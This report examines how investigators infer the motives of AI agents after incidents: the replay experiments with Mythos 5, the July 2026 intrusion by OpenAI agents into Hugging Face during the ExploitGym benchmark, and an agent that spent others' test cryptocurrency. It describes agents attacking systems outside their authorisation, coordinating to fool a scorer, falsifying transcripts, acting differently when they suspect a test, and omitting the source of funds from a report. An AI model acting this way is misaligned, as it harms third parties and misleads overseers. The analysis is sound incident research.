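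The company calls this evidence weak. The first tool can make things up, and the second scores only single words. The first tool also described as rationalisations 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions in which the model claimed to be doing no harm. But in those answers the model was arguing for continuing, so the tool may just have summarised the text.

Even an accurate reading would show only that the model represented a doubt, not that the doubt influenced its action. Researchers can test for influence by changing activations, but this is also difficult. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes attempts to alter the activations of two small models so that they would behave as though their prompt had contained a suggested answer. Closely reproducing the activations that the suggestion causes was not necessarily enough to reproduce the behaviour.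 A nearly correct description of a model's internal state can therefore still miss what matters for the action.

### When an edit changes nothing

If an agent acts the same after an edit, the belief or aim that the experimenters tried to change may have been irrelevant. Or the agent may not have believed the new information, or may have believed it and not cared. The edit may also have looked so artificial that the agent ignored it or took it as a sign of a test.

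Asking the agent afterwards helps detect disbelief. In the package incident, Mythos 5 was much more likely to write that its target might be real when it had evidence of this, so it had at least noticed the evidence. But when the researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it said so in only 17% of answers, compared with 10% without the evidence, a difference within the margin of error. Disbelief therefore remains a good explanation for many of those replays. It is less plausible in AISI's experiment, where the model said the attack would cause harm and still attacked, unless the question itself made it reconsider.

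A stronger edit can test for indifference. Mythos 5 stopped using the original route once a line of output ruled out a simulation, so it was not always indifferent to whether its target was real. To check whether an edit's artificiality caused a change in behaviour, experimenters can insert neutral text of similar length, as Anthropic did with the research model. For the deleted test, they might add a note about the shop's opening hours. If that reduced deletions as much as the note about the discount rule, the rule's content would not explain the reduction.

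Changes in behaviour can also mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Opus 5.5 refrained from attacking partly because it was more aware that it might be being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognised the simulation too often. An agent that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently in ordinary use. According to the Indian Express, AISI also acknowledges that its experiments covered only cybersecurity tests and that written reasoning alone cannot establish what drove a model's actions.

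Both organisations have asked METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for an initial eight weeks and covers all four incidents, including the one without replay experiments. METR can examine traces from outside the incident period and interview employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 trace from the package incident. Outsiders can use it to dispute Anthropic's reading of the agent's reasoning, but they would need access to the model to repeat the replays.

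## Case reports: how investigators attributed motives after incidents

After an incident, investigators often cannot rerun the model and must rely on records, and they seldom have all of them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Observers with different records disagreed about what the agents were trying to do.

### One intrusion, different records

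The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives each agent a piece of software and a known weakness in it. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone.

Hugging Face saw only what reached its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used language-model agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company concluded an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end", which identifies the kind of attacker but not the motive. According to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, the company later published a timeline of about 17,600 actions in some 6,280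 clusters, reconstructed from the agents' logs on a code sandbox. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), quotes the company's conclusion that the agents wanted to "steal the test solutions" instead of solving the challenge.

OpenAI's first account gave the same motive, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The two accounts may not be independent, because Hugging Face's summary includes facts about how OpenAI ran the evaluation, which presumably came from OpenAI.

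Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used this board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that grades the tasks.

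Hugging Face's log could hardly have shown the agent's motive. When an agent downloads a private dataset of earlier test runs, the download looks the same whether the agent wants to copy a solution or learn how somebody graded those runs.

### The argument by elimination

One argument against theft as the motive is that the agents could already produce flags before the attack. The first message on the main board was posted late on 8 July. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and one of them checked the method against its real flag. Hundreds of agents turned to attacking Hugging Face only on 11 July, two days after they could have stopped if flags were all they wanted.

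The agents continued because they believed the scorer would read each transcript to see how the agent had obtained its flag. They inferred this from the ExploitGym paper, and their instructions said that they would fail if they used anything but the intended weakness. Agents that had seen their flag by another route called themselves "poisoned". But OpenAI's version of the benchmark made no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

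The argument that Wijk and colleagues make can be set out in four steps:

1. The agents could already produce the flags, so a need for flags does not explain the attack.
2. Many agents were confident that their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and for those tasks there was no legitimate solution to steal.
3. The agents thought the scorer would reject a flag with the wrong history. They therefore needed a way to fool it, and had to know how it worked.
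4. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal this.

By chance, the incident provided something like the behavioural test for intention that Ward and colleagues propose. The agents already had the flags and carried on, so having them was not the aim. Under either explanation, the overall goal was still a passing score. The explanations differ on the intermediate goal, meaning how breaking into Hugging Face was supposed to help the agents get that score.

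Inferring the agents' purpose also requires knowing their false belief about how OpenAI scored the tasks. An observer who knew the real scoring method but not this belief would have found most of their work pointless.

### Direct evidence of interest in the scorer

The messages and transcripts also support the second half of the argument, which needs its own evidence because ruling out one motive does not establish another. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most activity on the board went into three projects: replacing the real targets with easier ones, altering the records of the agents' own runs, and interfering with the grading.

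Some agents risked their own tasks to learn about the scorer. One agreed to end its run early for such an experiment, although it had a very large budget left. Giving up that budget would be strong evidence of the agent's purpose, but the agent considered itself poisoned and saw almost no value in continuing, so the sacrifice may have seemed small.

During the attack, the board's most active early coordinator asked other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's network and the ExploitGym targets. It seemed to lose interest when they found none, which fits a plan to tamper with the test better than a plan to copy answers. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

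Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason they expressed.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
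| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent received 3.7 tags, and at least 86 of the 100 must have received both of the two most common ones, so these counts cannot show which motive was primary. Wijk and colleagues use a second classification for that, in which the primary motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other runs for about 30%. They did not check this classification carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. If the classifier wrongly assigned 15 of the 100 agents to the scorer instead of to solutions, the two groups would be about equal in size.

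### Explanations that survive

"Answers" can mean flags or worked solutions, and the argument completely rules out only flags as the motive, because they were no longer worth stealing. A worked solution that used the intended weakness would still have been valuable to any agent whose task was possible, because it would have satisfied even the strict scorer that the agents imagined. The agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that it might retrieve earlier agents' hidden logs for its exact task. Interest in Hugging Face on the board had begun when an agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's runs on a similar benchmark. Hugging Face's phrase "test solutions" could cover such material, so its conclusion may be more incomplete than wrong.

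Many agents may not have had a definite plan. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often could not say how the attack would help them and hoped to come across something interesting to share. Some may have joined because others had. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Agents also assigned one another tasks, which the recipients may have treated as instructions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

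The board could also have made the agents' stated reasons more alike. An agent that arrived on 11 July could have read there why others were attacking Hugging Face and repeated that explanation in its own reasoning. If so, the 97 agents that mentioned the scorer did not reach that idea independently. The scorer is therefore better supported as an explanation of the board's shared projects than of why any particular agent joined them.

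There is clearer evidence that agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". In the 10 to 30 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, no agent decided that the attack was an intended part of the exercise, unlike the Anthropic models that treated real systems as simulated. One agent refused to take part after recognising the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, calling it social engineering. Such restraint was rare, and no agent alerted a human, although a search of all the transcripts found three to six that considered doing so.

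### Sorting messages by purpose

The investigators sorted the board's messages in two ways. The first used text patterns to classify each message by its form. For 7 to 13 July, they counted 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,261 questions or requests, 6,716 results and 3,810 attempts at coordination, as well as automated logs and files. These categories resemble speech-act classes, and they suit the material because the messages had readers. But they don't distinguish requests for help with a legitimate solution from requests for help with deceiving the scorer.

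The second method sorted messages by the project they served. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts in sections, picked out the most important messages each agent had written or read, and summarised what they meant in context. An AI agent then listed 56 kinds of work, and GPT-5.6 Terra assigned each message to one of them. The investigators grouped the kinds of work into broader categories, such as solving the tasks, fooling the scorer and attacking Hugging Face.

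The classifier was very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so Wijk and colleagues merged the two categories. The confusion is understandable, because agents that altered their transcripts usually did so to trick the scorer. Merging the categories does little to weaken the conclusion that the agents cared about the scorer, but it means these counts can't be used to measure how much of the work went into falsifying records.

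At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. If that was their aim, misleading human readers would have been a side effect, but an altered transcript would still mislead them.

### Records with gaps and false entries

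The three researchers visited OpenAI three times, for six days in total. They began the first visit with about 80 transcripts and ended it with about 285. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of intrusion, and they covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. The final set was far more complete. In a sample of 100 messages, the researchers found the exact action behind 93 and the probable writer of about six more. They estimate that the set included slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

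In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified the record of what happened when it ran a command. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. An earlier search for deception had missed the practice, and they discovered it only on their third visit. Anyone who infers an agent's purpose from a trace assumes that the trace records what the agent did, which was not true of these transcripts.

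The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which matter when an argument depends on what the agents learned first. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Errors of seconds or minutes would not affect an argument about a gap of two days.

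A more serious gap is how the attack ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, probably because something external shut them down. The eleven that an AI analyst had ranked as the main coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. How the agents used the stolen material would have been some of the best evidence of why they wanted it. An agent looking for a solution would probably have submitted a copied one, while an agent studying the scorer would have changed how it presented its flag. Wijk and colleagues did not carefully examine what the agents submitted.

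### AI analysts with sympathies

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and no one could have read them in the time available, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. Errors like these would make motives look better than they were, but they would not obviously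 favour the scorer over theft as the motive, since both are forms of cheating.

The model used for the analysis also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, so some of the agents it assessed were instances of itself. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but say they might have missed some.

The other 95% or so were instances of an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* likewise attributes the intrusion primarily to this model. OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access, so the investigators could not question it or replay its runs. In a replay, they could have told an agent that the scorer checked only the flag. If the agent had then left Hugging Face alone, that would have been much better evidence of its motive than any count of stated reasons.

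### Criticism of the access terms

OpenAI agreed seven questions with the investigators and set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes the limited dates. The agreement excluded questions about whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published quotations are paraphrases.

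Critics argued online that this was not an independent inquiry. The company under investigation had chosen the scope, could edit the result and could decline to invite the same people again. Some also objected to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack.

The investigators had published these terms themselves. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledge that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to them without acknowledgement in the report. They also note that OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied broader data when they raised doubts about completeness.

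This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that OpenAI dictated the findings. The conclusion about the scorer is unflattering to the company, since it attributes the incident to an organised effort to corrupt a test rather than a simple theft. It is a less satisfactory answer to concerns about scope, because honest answers to seven questions leave the excluded ones open. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and researchers told the investigators that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. That history could help show how far the agents were following a habit from training.

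According to The Decoder, METR said before the inquiry that a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The investigators spoke to nine researchers, but they did not have the main model or its training data.

### An agent that spent someone else's test money

A smaller OpenAI incident needed much less investigation. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* recounts how a research model related to GPT-5.6 Sol was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The task included putting some programs on Sepolia, a test network whose currency has no monetary value. The agent needed this currency to pay the fees, but the services that give it away did not provide any. It then searched for accounts with publicly known recovery phrases and found one with enough currency.

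The agent considered whether using the funds was ethical. It reasoned that they were "effectively abandoned" and worthless, and spent some of them. Its final report omitted the source of the money.

The agent almost certainly spent the money to complete its task. The task was ordinary and required the currency, and the agent tried a permitted source first and used the money as the task required. Nothing suggests that it wanted the money for its own sake. OpenAI's assessment was that the model had relied on its own judgement about harm instead of getting the account holder's permission.

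The justification's effect on the decision is less certain. The agent had already gone looking for other people's accounts when it raised the ethical question, so it may have been defending a plan it would have followed anyway. Investigators with access to the model could replay the decision with currency that had value. If the agent still spent it, the decision would not have depended on the claim that the money was worthless.

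The omission is even harder to interpret, because the record doesn't show whether the agent left out the source of the funds deliberately. The agent had considered an objection, which gave it a reason to hide the source. But it had also dismissed the objection, and a short report on completed work may leave out many details. Asking the agent directly where the funds came from might have been informative, as questions about the special cases were in Ghosh's experiment.

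### Why cases do not give rates

A case report can prove that something is possible. The Hugging Face inquiry established that agents can organise themselves to deceive a grader they have largely imagined, and it produced an explanation that experimenters could test. The inquiry reported many percentages, but they cannot show how often agents do this.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board (58%) joined the attack. This is not the probability that an agent would attack an outside company, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the investigators analysed only those that had found the board. The 700 also did not decide independently. Nearly all were instances of one model, and they read the same messages and gave each other work, so in some respects they are closer to one case than to 700. Many also had impossible tasks, which is unusual in ordinary use.

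Comparing incidents does not solve the problem, because nobody knows how many go unnoticed or unreported. The cryptocurrency case took place on 26 June, but OpenAI did not discover it until 25 September. Fortune (2026) reports that no US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents, although the EU's AI Act may. METR had documented 44 incidents at four companies by May 2026, according to The Decoder, but calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which an incident could have occurred.

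The same goes for comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack and in the UK institute's incident, where OpenAI says the model was looking for a way into the simulated network. A related model spent the test currency. These appearances may reflect a tendency of the model, or only how often OpenAI and others run it and how closely they watch it.
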